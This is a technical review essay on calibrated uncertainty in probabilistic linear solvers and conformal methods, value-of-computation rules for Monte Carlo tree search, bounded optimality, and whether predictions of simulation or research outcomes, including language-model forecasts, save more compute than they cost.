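In an extreme case, A is the identity matrix, each of the 100 unknowns has a standard normal prior, and the method starts from zero. Then b is the answer, the first direction points straight at it, and the method is exact after one step. But the formula is based on knowing only one weighted sum of the unknowns, so it still gives a variance of 1 in each of the other 99 directions. A method that found the unknowns one at a time in a fixed order would be calibrated. After one step it would correctly give a variance of 0 for one unknown and 1 for each of the others, but it would need 100 steps to finish.

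The 2018 paper acknowledges that the stated uncertainty is too wide because the directions depend on the answer. A truncated Lanczos run gives too little uncertainty, because its approximation to the inverse leaves no variance in unexplored directions.

*Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG* (2022) includes a version that starts from a random direction. Its search directions don't depend on the solution, so its uncertainty should be calibrated, but they are no longer chosen to move toward the solution. *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (2025) proposes another fix that uses randomness. It also points out that using the inverse of A as the prior covariance is impractical, because in general the posterior covariance can't be calculated without that inverse, and having it would make the solver unnecessary.

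### Linear solvers with a proof of calibration

*Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) describes a trade-off between speed and calibration in linear solvers. Solvers that choose their search directions cleverly converge fast but tend to misestimate their errors, while the existing calibrated solvers converge slowly. The paper calls BayesCG "not truly Bayesian" because it does not account for how its search directions are chosen.

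They study solvers that repeat an affine step, x → Gx + f, where the matrix G doesn't depend on the answer. The solver starts with a normal prior, and each step transforms the whole distribution as well as the estimate. They prove that every such solver is strongly calibrated as long as it leaves the exact solution unchanged.

A single equation with one unknown is enough to show the idea of the proof. To solve 2x = b, the solver repeats the step x → 0.5x + 0.25b. This step leaves the exact solution, b/2, unchanged and halves the distance of any other estimate from it. If b is 1.6 and the solver starts from 0, the first three estimates are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the true answer is 0.8. With a standard normal prior for x, the stated standard deviation starts at 1 and also halves at each step, so after three steps it is 0.125, and the actual error is 0.1. If the answers really have a standard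 deviation of 1 around the starting guess, the errors after three steps have a standard deviation of exactly 0.125.

The paper also proves that every properly Bayesian linear solver with normal posteriors belongs to this family. Conjugate gradients fall outside it because their steps depend on the answer. The related Krylov methods also fall outside it. The paper calls them the workhorse for sparse systems, whose tables consist mostly of zeros.

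Hegde and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off with multigrid, a fast affine method that solves a coarse version of the problem and uses the result to correct the solution to the full one. Working out its uncertainty by hand takes a lot of algebra, so their software records the operations in an ordinary multigrid program and builds the probabilistic version automatically. On a global temperature map with 36,450 points, the multigrid version reduced prediction error much faster than two competitors, one of them based on BayesCG. The multigrid version then stopped improving, and the BayesCG version ended with a similar error.

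The theorem assumes that the true answers come from the solver's prior, which is a Gaussian process. Real temperatures don't, so the theorem can't establish whether the uncertainties for the temperature map were right. The experiments measured prediction error and a score for the stated distributions, but not how often the stated intervals contained the truth.

### Right on average and wrong in places

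Weiland and Hennig (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws*, counted how often the solver's intervals contained the true values. A conservation law describes a quantity, such as mass, that moves but doesn't appear or vanish without a source. In their test, a pollutant enters groundwater at two unknown places, ten noisy sensors measure its concentration, and the solver estimates both the concentration and the sources across a square region.

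They set the scale of the uncertainty on 10 random problems. For every point, they divided the error by the stated standard deviation and squared the result. They then multiplied the prior variance by the average of these squares. An average of 4, for example, would have doubled the standard deviation. After this correction, they checked coverage on 200 random problems.

For the concentration, the 50% intervals contained the true value 59% of the time, but the 95% intervals contained it only 88% of the time, so it fell outside them more than twice as often as it should have. For the sources, the 50% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, and the 95% intervals contained it nearly 95% of the time. However, a map of the 95% results showed slight overconfidence in the interior, where the sources were.

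Weiland and Hennig explain that their prior spreads uncertainty evenly over the region, while the errors are concentrated around the sources. Averaging over the region can hide this mismatch. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 1 everywhere, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in nine tenths of the region and 2.78 in the rest. The average squared error is then about 1, which matches the stated variance.

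| Part of the region | Truth inside the 50% interval | Truth inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet nine tenths | 82% | 99.99% |
| Active tenth | 19% | 52% |
| Whole region | 76% | 95% |

In the active tenth, which is probably the part a user cares about most, these intervals miss the true value almost half the time. A user who checked only the average spread, or only the overall coverage at 95%, would still approve them.

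Cockayne and colleagues study the same problem with a random function whose typical size doubles from left to right. A program that fits a single scale gets an intermediate value, so it is underconfident on the left and overconfident on the right. A test in the middle is likely to miss this, so they use half of the simulated problems to find where calibration looks worst and the other half to test it there. This detected the miscalibration more reliably than always testing in the middle.

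The groundwater study is also limited as evidence about computation because its coverage figures reflect missing measurements more than unfinished calculation. In a related experiment, refining the grid from 31 to 101 points per side hardly changed the error, which came mostly from having only ten noisy sensors. Weiland and Hennig warn users not to rely on the stated uncertainty in high-stakes settings without independent validation.

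### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use past errors to adjust intervals and don't need a correct prior. Suppose the engineer has both a forecast and a full run for 19 problems. For each one, she divides the size of the forecast's error by its stated standard deviation, and the largest ratio is 3.1. For a new problem, she gives an interval of 3.1 stated standard deviations on either side of the forecast. If the new problem comes from the same source as the other 19, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the result of the full run.

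This guarantee is an average over the calibration problems she might have had, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains. Across possible sets of n calibration problems, the true coverage of her intervals follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1) times the miss rate, rounded down. With 19 problems and a 5% miss rate, l is 1, and about one calibration set in ten gives true coverage below 89%. With 199 problems, about one in ten gives coverage below about 93%.

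The guarantee also holds only on average over the new problems. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage can be too low in some regions and too high in others, and that no method can meaningfully guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the distribution. The active tenth of the region above could therefore still have only 52% coverage after a conformal correction.

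A guarantee on the average miss rate still limits how widespread such failures can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from Markov's inequality. If the average miss rate is at most 5%, at most a tenth of inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more. The simplified region comes close to this limit, with a 48% miss rate in a tenth of its area.

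Researchers are trying to make the guarantee more local. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes two approaches, changing how the method scores errors and giving more weight to calibration problems near the new one. These give local coverage that is approximate or becomes correct as the data grow. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software that measures how far a method falls short of local coverage.

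### What would settle the matter for a given use

Coverage alone isn't enough to choose between methods, because a method that makes no use of its data and always returns the prior is strongly calibrated. Cockayne and colleagues therefore advise users to consider other qualities, such as how efficiently a method uses its data. Some scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, reward both calibration and informative forecasts. The logarithmic score's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the true answer. The next table applies it to the small example with a standard normal answer.

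| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 90% | 1.07 |
| Variance too large by a factor of two | 98% | 1.17 |
| Variance too small by a factor of two | 76% | 1.23 |
| Ignores the data and returns the prior | 90% | 1.42 |
| Wrong sign | 54% | 3.07 |

The method that ignores the data has perfect coverage but a higher penalty than either method with the wrong variance, so a user who checked only coverage would choose it over both. Checking only the penalty could lead a user to accept intervals that miss the truth 24% of the time when they should miss 10%.

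Testing on held-out problems can answer most of the question for a particular use. The engineer would collect designs like those she expects to simulate, set some aside before anyone tunes the method, and run the full simulation on them. She would check coverage separately for the kinds of design and the parts of the house that matter to her, then compare the method's penalty with that of a simple baseline. LeDuc's figures suggest that testing 20 designs would reveal only gross miscalibration, and that a moderate fault could go undetected even with 200. If she later starts designing office blocks, she'll need new test problems.

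## Whether explicit uncertainty improves the control of simulations

Calibration is only indirect evidence that a program will choose its simulations well. A more direct test gives two programs the same number of simulations and compares their decisions. Researchers have mostly done this with Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go. Its standard rule for choosing simulations needs no prior, which makes it a demanding baseline for any method that does.

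### Tree search and the UCT rule

A program using Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. It repeats four steps:

1. Start at the root and follow the tree downwards, choosing one move at each position, until some move has not been tried.
2. Add the position after that move to the tree.
3. Finish the game with quick, often random, moves.
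4. Include the result in the running average of every move along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the highest average.

The choices in step 1 determine where the simulations go. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed treating each position as a separate bandit problem and using a bandit rule called UCB1. The rule picks the move with the highest value of

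x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average result of move i on a scale from 0 to 1, nᵢ is the number of times the search has tried it, and n is the total number of tries at that position. The second term is called the exploration bonus. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search ignores it. It is also a margin of error, since for independent results the true mean exceeds the whole expression with a probability of at most 1/n⁴. Applying UCB1 at every position in the tree gives UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees".

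The case for UCT is strong. A programmer can write it in a few lines, and it uses only counts and averages. It can't suffer from a bad prior, whereas the reasoner who wrongly held a uniform prior did worse by running a simulation. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's tests on random game trees, UCT needed a number of simulations roughly proportional to the square root of the number of possible games, which is about as good as alpha-beta search. They also argued that its chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the simulations continue.

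*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) points out a gap in that last argument. The original proof treats certain quantities as independent, but they aren't, because the results returned from a position shift as the search below it changes its choices. The paper proves convergence for a version whose bonus is proportional to n^(1/4)/√nᵢ. The Go program AlphaGo Zero used a similar bonus, proportional to √n/nᵢ.

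Convergence can also take far too long. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain of decisions in which the player can leave at any step for a reward that shrinks the longer she waits, but receives the highest reward for staying to the end. With 20 steps and a typical bonus, an AlphaGo-style search needs more than 10⁷⁷ simulations to reach the end for the first time, according to the paper's formula, while checking every path in a tree of that depth takes about a million. (The paper prints a larger number than 10⁷⁷ for this case, but it doesn't follow from the formula.)

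A defender can answer that real problems are rarely this deceptive. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case results of this kind do not explain why UCT does so well in Go with a limited number of simulations.

### A simulated loss costs no more than a simulated win

Nicholas Hay and Stuart Russell objected to the bandit formula in their 2011 report, and Hay and colleagues restated the objection in 2012. In a bandit problem, the gambler receives a real payoff from every trial, and so has a reason to keep playing the machine that looks best. Simulated games earn nothing, and simulating a terrible move takes about as long as simulating an excellent one, so the program should choose simulations for what they may reveal about the final decision.

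Theorists express the difference with two kinds of regret. Cumulative regret adds up the losses from every trial, and UCB1 keeps it low. Simple regret counts only the loss from the final choice. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) explains that simple regret suits a search inside a simulator, because only the recommended action has real consequences.

Suppose one move wins 70% of its simulated games and another wins 50%, and the program can run 200 simulations. UCB1 will give about 151 to the better move and 49 to the worse one. If a program fixed that split in advance, it would prefer the worse move about 0.6% of the time. An even split would reduce this to about 0.2%, because most of the error in the comparison comes from the move with fewer simulations.

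The objection is weaker below the root. UCT values a position by averaging the games that pass through it, and this average is a good estimate only if most of those games follow good moves. Favouring the best-looking move therefore has a purpose there. Tolpin and Shimony (2012) accept this in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* and propose changing the rule only at the root.

Hay and colleagues add that bandit rules don't specify when to stop, because their designers had endless sequences of trials in mind. A program that must play a move needs a way to determine when it has simulated enough, but UCB1 keeps selecting another simulation even when one move is certainly best.

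### Looking far ahead at one option

A program that runs the simulation with the highest estimated value often stops too early if it estimates that value only one step ahead. Suppose the best option so far has an estimated success rate of 0.8, and the program has never simulated another option, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One success would raise the new option's estimate only to 2/3. The program would still choose the original option, so the first simulation has no value by itself.

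Four successes in a row would raise the estimate to 5/6. The program could plan to simulate the new option until it fails, up to four times. The plan succeeds with probability 1/5 and then gains 5/6 − 4/5, so its average gain is 0.0067. It takes about 2.1 simulations on average. If each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the gain, the plan is clearly worthwhile.

The blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues finds such plans because it looks many steps ahead at one option at a time, but it misses any plan that needs results from two options. The program can work out its plans in advance for many possible values of the best alternative (Hay and colleagues used 129) and look them up during the search, so the amount of planning doesn't depend on the number of options.

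### A rule for programs without a prior

A program needs a prior to use the blinkered policy, but Hay and colleagues' upper bound on the value of a simulation requires only averages and counts. Let α be the option with the highest average, and suppose the program runs all its N remaining simulations on another option i, whose average after nᵢ simulations is lower by d.

1. Even if every new simulation succeeds, i's average will end up ahead of α's by at most N(1 − x̄_α)/(N + nᵢ), which is less than N(1 − x̄_α)/nᵢ.
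2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true mean, gives at most 2 exp(−1.37 d²nᵢ) for the chance that i overtakes α.
3. Multiplying the two and dividing by N gives a limit on the value per simulation:

(2(1 − x̄_α)/nᵢ) exp(−1.37 d²nᵢ).

Simulating α further is useful only if its average might fall below that of the second-best option, β. In the formula for α, x̄_β therefore replaces 1 − x̄_α, n_α replaces nᵢ, and α's lead over β replaces d. The program simulates the option with the highest limit and can stop when every limit is below the cost of a simulation.

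| Move | Simulations so far | Average | UCB1 score | Limit on value per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.00004 |
| B | 50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00077 |
| C | 20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.00003 |

UCB1 would simulate A again, although A is already well ahead and its value is the least uncertain. The new rule chooses B, the option most likely to turn out better than A.

However, the rule takes a shortcut to avoid needing a prior. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often samples mislead when the success rate is fixed, but the rule uses it to limit the chance that B will overtake A given the results already seen, which does depend on a prior. The formula puts that chance at 13% or less. But if every move of B's kind were known to win 90% of the time, B's 25 wins in 50 would be a rare run of bad luck, and B would almost certainly overtake A given enough simulations. The formula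 is therefore safer for ranking simulations than for setting a guaranteed limit on their value.

### Tests with 25 options

Hay and colleagues first tested the blinkered policy on problems with 25 options, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each simulation carried a penalty, and they measured regret as the loss from choosing an inferior option plus the total penalty for simulating. Over 1,000 trials, the blinkered policy had the lowest average regret across a wide range of penalties. The one-step policy soon stopped improving because the best of 25 such options has an expected success rate of 0.96, so the program quickly finds a leader that no single result can displace.

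UCB1 still did worse than the blinkered policy when combined with a good stopping rule, so its choice of simulations was part of the problem. But the success rates in the test were drawn from exactly the distribution that the blinkered policy assumed. The test therefore shows how much a correct prior can help, and gives little evidence about how much an approximate one would.

The second test ran 10,000 trials and gave every rule the same fixed budget, from 200 to 2,000 simulations. Two versions of the prior-free rule did considerably better than UCB1 at every budget. The rules did not choose when to stop, so the whole gain came from choosing better simulations.

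Some of that gain doesn't require estimating the value of a simulation. Tolpin and Shimony tried two simpler rules on problems with 32 options. One gives half the simulations to the option that currently looks best and divides the rest among the others. The other is UCB1 with √n in place of ln n, which makes it explore more. In the table above, it would choose C. Both rules had lower simple regret than UCB1 across the whole range of budgets, so designing a rule for the final choice helps even without those estimates.

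Tolpin and Shimony built random trees with 32 moves at the root, designed to mislead a search that samples evenly. They compared several rules for sampling at the root, with UCT used below it. A rule based on a rough value estimate gave the lowest regret, ahead of the simple rules and plain UCT. The budgets were again fixed, because they thought the estimate was too crude for deciding when to stop.

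### Go on a small board

Go was a harder test, because programmers had spent years refining UCT for it. Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a leading open-source Go program, so that the prior-free rule chose simulations at the root and UCT chose them below it. On a 9×9 board, the new version played 1,000 games against Pachi's own UCT engine at each setting, with budgets between 5,000 and 15,000 simulations per move. It did best at 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64% of games. The standard error for 1,000 games is about 1.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain that result.

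The new version also stopped searching when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. The UCT engine could save simulations too, but it kept its original stopping rule. Hay and colleagues chose the threshold, one in a million, after trying several values in games against the same opponent. They report that stopping early and carrying simulations forward improved the results substantially.

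The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. Stopping early led to badly chosen moves when there were few simulations, and the simulations it saved for later moves were worth little when there were many. This pattern suggests that stopping early contributed a good deal to the 64%.

*VOI-aware MCTS* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012), another paper from the same year, came closer to isolating the effect of how simulations are chosen. It gave both engines the same average number of simulations per move, and the value-based rule still won more games than UCT at most budgets. But the engines could have spread their simulations differently over the game.

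### How much better timing can do alone

A program can gain a lot by distributing its thinking time well, even with no model of what its simulations are worth. Huang, Coulom and Lin tested this in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*, using their program Erica on a full 19×19 board. With each rule, Erica played 500 games against another program, GNU Go, and had 40 seconds per game. Each row of the table adds a rule to the row above.

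| Time rule | Games won | Time Erica used |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 1/80 of the remaining time on each move | 43.2% | 27.2 s |
| Spend less in the opening | 47.4% | 21.2 s |
| Think half as long again if the most-tried move doesn't have the highest score | 54.6% | 25.1 s |
| Think twice as long when losing | 60.0% | 27.5 s |

Erica's win rate rose by 17 percentage points with almost the same total thinking time. The board and opponent differed from those in the Pachi tests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that better timing could produce a gain as large as the one Hay and colleagues found. The third rule responds to a kind of uncertainty, since a disagreement between the most-tried and highest-scoring moves is a sign that the search hasn't settled on a move.

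An experiment with four Go programs would separate the effect of how a program chooses simulations from the effect of when it stops. Two programs would use UCT at the root and two would use the value-based rule. In each pair, one program would run a fixed number of simulations per move and the other would stop when the estimated value of further simulation fell below a threshold. UCT could use the same threshold, because the formula for this value needs only averages and counts. All four would run the same total number of simulations per game, and the researchers would choose the thresholds on games excluded from the results. Two more programs, using the rule that gives half the simulations to the leading move, would show whether the value estimates add anything beyond the benefit of a better objective.

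None of this would test a prior, because the rule used in Go doesn't have one. To test one, researchers would have to add a program that learns its prior from earlier games and compare it with the prior-free rule under the same stopping conditions.

### Values further down the tree

The 2012 methods estimate the value of simulations only for moves at the root. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extend the estimates to later moves and use explicit priors. They start with an example of two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. Each box contains an unknown amount of money. You choose a room and then take one box.

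Suppose you choose between a room with two boxes and a room with five, and the amount in each box is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If you then have to pick a box without looking, both rooms are worth 50 on average. If you can look in every box first, the room with two is worth about 67 and the room with five about 83. So the value of a first move depends on how much the program will be able to compute before the next one.

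The static value of a move is the highest of the expected values of the later choices, which is correct if the program computes nothing more before making them. The dynamic value is the average of the highest value over the possible outcomes, which is correct if the program learns everything first. If the program can do only a limited number of further computations, the true value lies between the two. Sezener and Dayan choose the simulation that is expected to raise the static or dynamic value of the best root move the most.

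They tested the static rule on trees with 128 noisy endpoints and at most 128 simulations. The rule used explicit probabilities for the top four levels and UCT below them. When the payoffs at different endpoints were correlated, it had lower regret than all its rivals, including UCT and the 2012 value-based rule. Its prior included the correlations, so it could use one result to update its estimates for endpoints it hadn't tried. The rival methods couldn't use the correlations.

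When the payoffs were uncorrelated, the static rule only tied with Bayes UCT, a method that puts probability distributions into a formula much like UCT's. Both did better than the others. Because Bayes UCT still chooses simulations in the bandit style, the tie suggests that explicit probabilities can help even without a value-of-computation rule. All the budgets were fixed, so better decisions about when to stop can't explain these results. The comparison with the 2012 rule is harder to interpret, because that rule covered only the first level of the tree and the static rule covered four.

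In peg solitaire on a small board, the static rule did best when simulations were scarce. With larger budgets, the dynamic rule did about as well as Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each option from its posterior and tries the option with the highest draw. This fits the theory, since the static value assumes little further computing and the dynamic value assumes a great deal. But Sezener and Dayan tuned the priors for each problem, and they warn that calculating these values may be worthwhile only when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

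### Learning the rule instead

In his doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay instead had a program learn which simulation step to take next. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to good results. The rules it could learn included UCT and AlphaGo's rule as special cases. Starting from UCT, it found rules that beat UCT at the board game Hex when the number of computations was small.

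According to Langlois, in *Metalevel RL for MCTS*, the learned rule's inputs included visit counts, average results and depth in the tree, but not a probability distribution over each move's value. The rule therefore improved on UCT without an explicit representation of uncertainty, although a network trained this way may learn to treat a low visit count as a sign of uncertainty.

### The rules in use in 2025 and 2026

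Recent descriptions of tree search still use formulas based on counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a search over the reasoning of a language model, in which each move is the next sentence or paragraph of an argument. It selects the step with the highest value of

Q + cπ√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer, N counts visits to the current partial argument, n counts visits to the step being considered, and c is a constant. The factor π is the probability that the language model would write that step. Researchers often call π a prior, but it is a suggestion about where to look. It doesn't describe how uncertain Q is. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) also lists bandit-style exploration and learned priors of this kind among the ideas that make tree search work in practice.

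Tuisov derives UCT, a count-based rule, from the value of computation by a series of simplifications. He first looks only one simulation ahead, then considers each position separately from the decision at the root, and finally replaces the expected improvement with a confidence bound. The resulting rule is easy to compute, but it leaves out how far apart the root moves are, how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect the choice between them, and what one result implies about related positions. His argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from it how much these omissions matter in a real search.

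Explicit uncertainty could matter more when simulations are expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an AlphaZero-style search on a single mathematics problem that used up to 20 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), cost about $100 and took up to half an hour. The search kept abandoning promising lines of reasoning, including some with an estimated value of 1.0, the maximum. The researchers suspected that the exploration bonus was the cause, but further tests would have been too slow and expensive.

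By contrast, the prior-free formula would give no value to simulating any alternative if the leading step had an average of 1.0, because 1 − x̄_α would be zero. The program would only check the leading step again, and would stop once that was no longer worth the computing time.

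## Whether prediction costs less than it saves

Estimating what another simulation is worth also takes computing time. The rule without a prior that Hay and colleagues used for Go needs only counts and averages, so it adds almost nothing to the computing time of a search. Better predictions usually take more work. A sceptic can object that a prediction accurate enough to be useful may need as much computing as the run it was meant to replace. The sceptic can also object that working out how long to spend on prediction is another computation, which raises the question of how long to spend on that one, and so on without end.

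The first objection is right about some programs. A good cryptographic function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to learn anything about the output without running it. One can always assign equal probabilities, such as 10% to each possible digit, with almost no computation, but this will rarely change anyone's decision. The general algorithms for logical uncertainty take far more computation than they save. The algebra for a Gaussian process, however, takes negligible time compared with program runs that last a day each.

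### Scoring programs instead of deliberations

The regress is a problem for anyone who wants every deliberation to be the best possible. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes dropping that demand. It starts from perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant and is impossible because choosing takes time. A weaker standard requires only that a program eventually return the choice that was right when it started. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. I. J. Good's Type II rationality requires the best deliberation before each decision, but finding that deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem.

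Their own standard is bounded optimality. Let V(l, M, E) be the value of what happens when machine M runs program l in environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. Time spent deciding what to compute lowers V if it delays a useful action, so the definition doesn't need a separate term for it.

Suppose a reasoner faces a long series of choices like the earlier one, between a certain 60 and an option with a mean of 50. In half of them, the second option has a standard deviation of 10, and a simulation gains her 0.83 on average. In the other half, the standard deviation is 40 and the average gain is 11.45. Each simulation costs 5, and finding out the standard deviation costs 1.

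| Program | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never simulate | 60.0 |
| Always simulate | 61.1 |
| Find the standard deviation, and simulate only if it is 40 | 62.2 |
| As above, but first spend 0.5 on deciding whether to find it | 61.7 |

The third program scores highest of the four. It doesn't need to justify its first step, because the fourth program justifies its own and scores lower. The regress of justifications ends where another layer of deliberation no longer raises the average score.

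This is a good reply for a designer whose program will make thousands of similar decisions. Finding the best program is also a computation, but it happens only once. The reply is much weaker for a person considering a single simulation. Russell and Subramanian note that if a program is meant for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality is the same as Type II rationality, so the difficulty returns. The reply also depends on E, because a program that is optimal for one mix of problems may do badly on another.

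### Paying for the deliberation in advance

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway and colleagues tried to keep the up-front computation small. Their example is an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She has one supercomputer, and each simulation shows whether one city would suffer serious damage. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits.

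At the start, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage, so she would evacuate it. One reassuring simulation wouldn't change that decision, but two would. If she judged each simulation only by whether it could change her decision on its own, she would never run the first one.

Their method scores each possible simulation with a weighted sum of four quantities: its value if it were the last one, the value of knowing everything, the value of knowing everything about that city, and the cost. Before subtracting costs, the true value of computation lies between the first two, so the method only has to learn where in that range it falls. It finds the weights in advance by trying them on thousands of made-up problems. On the success-or-failure problems of Hay and colleagues, with two to five options, the learned rule reached 99.1% of the best possible score, compared with about 91% for the one-step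 rule.

In the tornado problem, choosing a simulation took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, choosing 95 15-minute simulations would use less than six minutes of the day. At every simulation length tested, the learned rule led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities.

Callaway and colleagues left training time out of this comparison, but it was probably short. Training on 10,000 practice problems, as in one of their other tests, with 50 choices each at 2 milliseconds per choice, would have taken about 17 minutes. The test also favoured the rule because the cities' risks followed the prior that the rule assumed.

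In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) criticize this method for spending too much time calculating its value estimates and for not scaling beyond small problems. Callaway and his co-authors had already conceded that the time needed to compute the exact value of knowing everything grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Budd and his colleagues instead train a neural network to decide whether a robot should keep planning or act. The network takes simple facts about the planner as input, such as the size of its search tree, so running it takes little time. It can also learn that stopping to plan is more harmful in some places than in others. A robot crossing a radioactive site, for instance, should plan where the radiation is low. The network outperformed several other controllers on two families of problems.

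### A break-even calculation

How much compute a prediction can use and still save compute overall depends on its accuracy and on how often runs are worth making. Suppose an engineer has many designs, and a share q of them are good. A full simulation takes R units of compute and shows for certain whether a design is good. A predictor takes c units per design and flags a share a of the good designs and a share b of the bad ones. She simulates only the flagged designs.

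Without the predictor, she pays R/q for each good design she finds. With it, she pays c + [qa + (1 − q)b]R for each design she considers, and finds a good one with probability qa. Dividing the second cost by qa and comparing it with R/q shows that the predictor saves money if

c/R < (1 − q)(a − b).

The table shows how much computation a predictor can use before it stops saving any, as a share of the computation one run takes. The figures are for predictors that are equally accurate on good and bad designs.

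| Share of designs that are good | 55% accurate | 70% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 36% | 72% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 8% |

When good designs are rare, even a mediocre predictor that uses a third as much compute as a run can save more compute than it uses. A perfect predictor saves little when most designs are good, because there are few bad runs to avoid.

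The formula applies when she has more designs than she could ever simulate, so missing a good one is no great loss. If her supply is limited, she has to count those losses. Suppose each run costs 100, each prediction costs 5, one design in ten is good, and the predictor is 70% accurate. If she simulates only the designs the predictor picks, she spends an average of 39 per design considered and finds 0.07 good ones. If she simulates everything, she spends 100 and finds 0.1. When a good design is worth less than about 560, she should do neither. Between about 560 and 2,030, she should use the predictor. Above that, she should simulate everything, because the missed designs are worth more than the predictor saves.

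The same example limits how much effort she should spend deciding whether to predict. If a good design is worth 1,500, she gains 66 per design by predicting and 50 by simulating everything. Choosing the wrong policy loses her 16 per design, so for a stock of ten designs she should spend at most 160 on the decision, which is less than the effort of two runs.

### Picking the better research idea

Machine-learning research is a good place to test this, since many experiments are expensive and most ideas disappoint. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could pick the better of two research ideas before anyone tried them. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and took the winner to be the method that did better on a majority of three or more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's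 GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 later pairs.

The trained system picked the winner 77% of the time. GPT-4.1, with the same search tool but without that training, scored 52%. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 and a majority vote of five experts on 22. A lead of seven pairs is suggestive, but the sample is small. In the most relevant test, each comparison was between an unpublished idea and an existing method, and the system got 21 of 33 right (63.6%). Someone guessing would do that well about 8% of the time.

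Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of those unpublished ideas. If the 63.6% accuracy held equally for good and bad ideas, and half the ideas were good, then by the break-even formula each prediction could take up to about 14 hours of work before it stopped saving effort. A language model's answer should take far less, so the forecasts would probably have saved effort even at this modest accuracy. Wen and colleagues didn't measure any saving. They also scored only which idea the system picked, so we can't tell from their results whether it could have given calibrated probabilities for its picks.

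### Predicting the size of an effect

A researcher with many ideas also needs to know how much each one would help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether language models can predict this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using eight small tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Language models proposed 288 changes to working solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then carried them out. Five models predicted each new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. The analysis covers 269 of the changes.

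The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, meaning a straight line through the points accounts for about half the variation. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 reached 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds.

Users see the prediction first and want to know what outcome to expect, and for that purpose the predictions were too bold. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 (in standard deviations for the task), the user should expect about 0.8. This is the slope of actual change against predicted change, which equals R² divided by the published slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. The other four models give between 0.6 and 0.75. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because an actual change of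 2 went with a prediction of only about 1.2 from the best model. But a calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would also seem to underestimate the largest changes, since it can't foresee all the reasons for them.

These forecasts would still be useful for ranking. If the effects of ideas are normally distributed, the idea that a forecaster ranks first has, on average, √R² times the gain of the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5. The best of ten ideas is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the top-ranked idea would be about 1.08 standard deviations better. Running four randomly chosen ideas and keeping the best gives 1.03. Ten forecasts and one run therefore do about as well as four runs, and they save money if each forecast costs less than 30% of a run.

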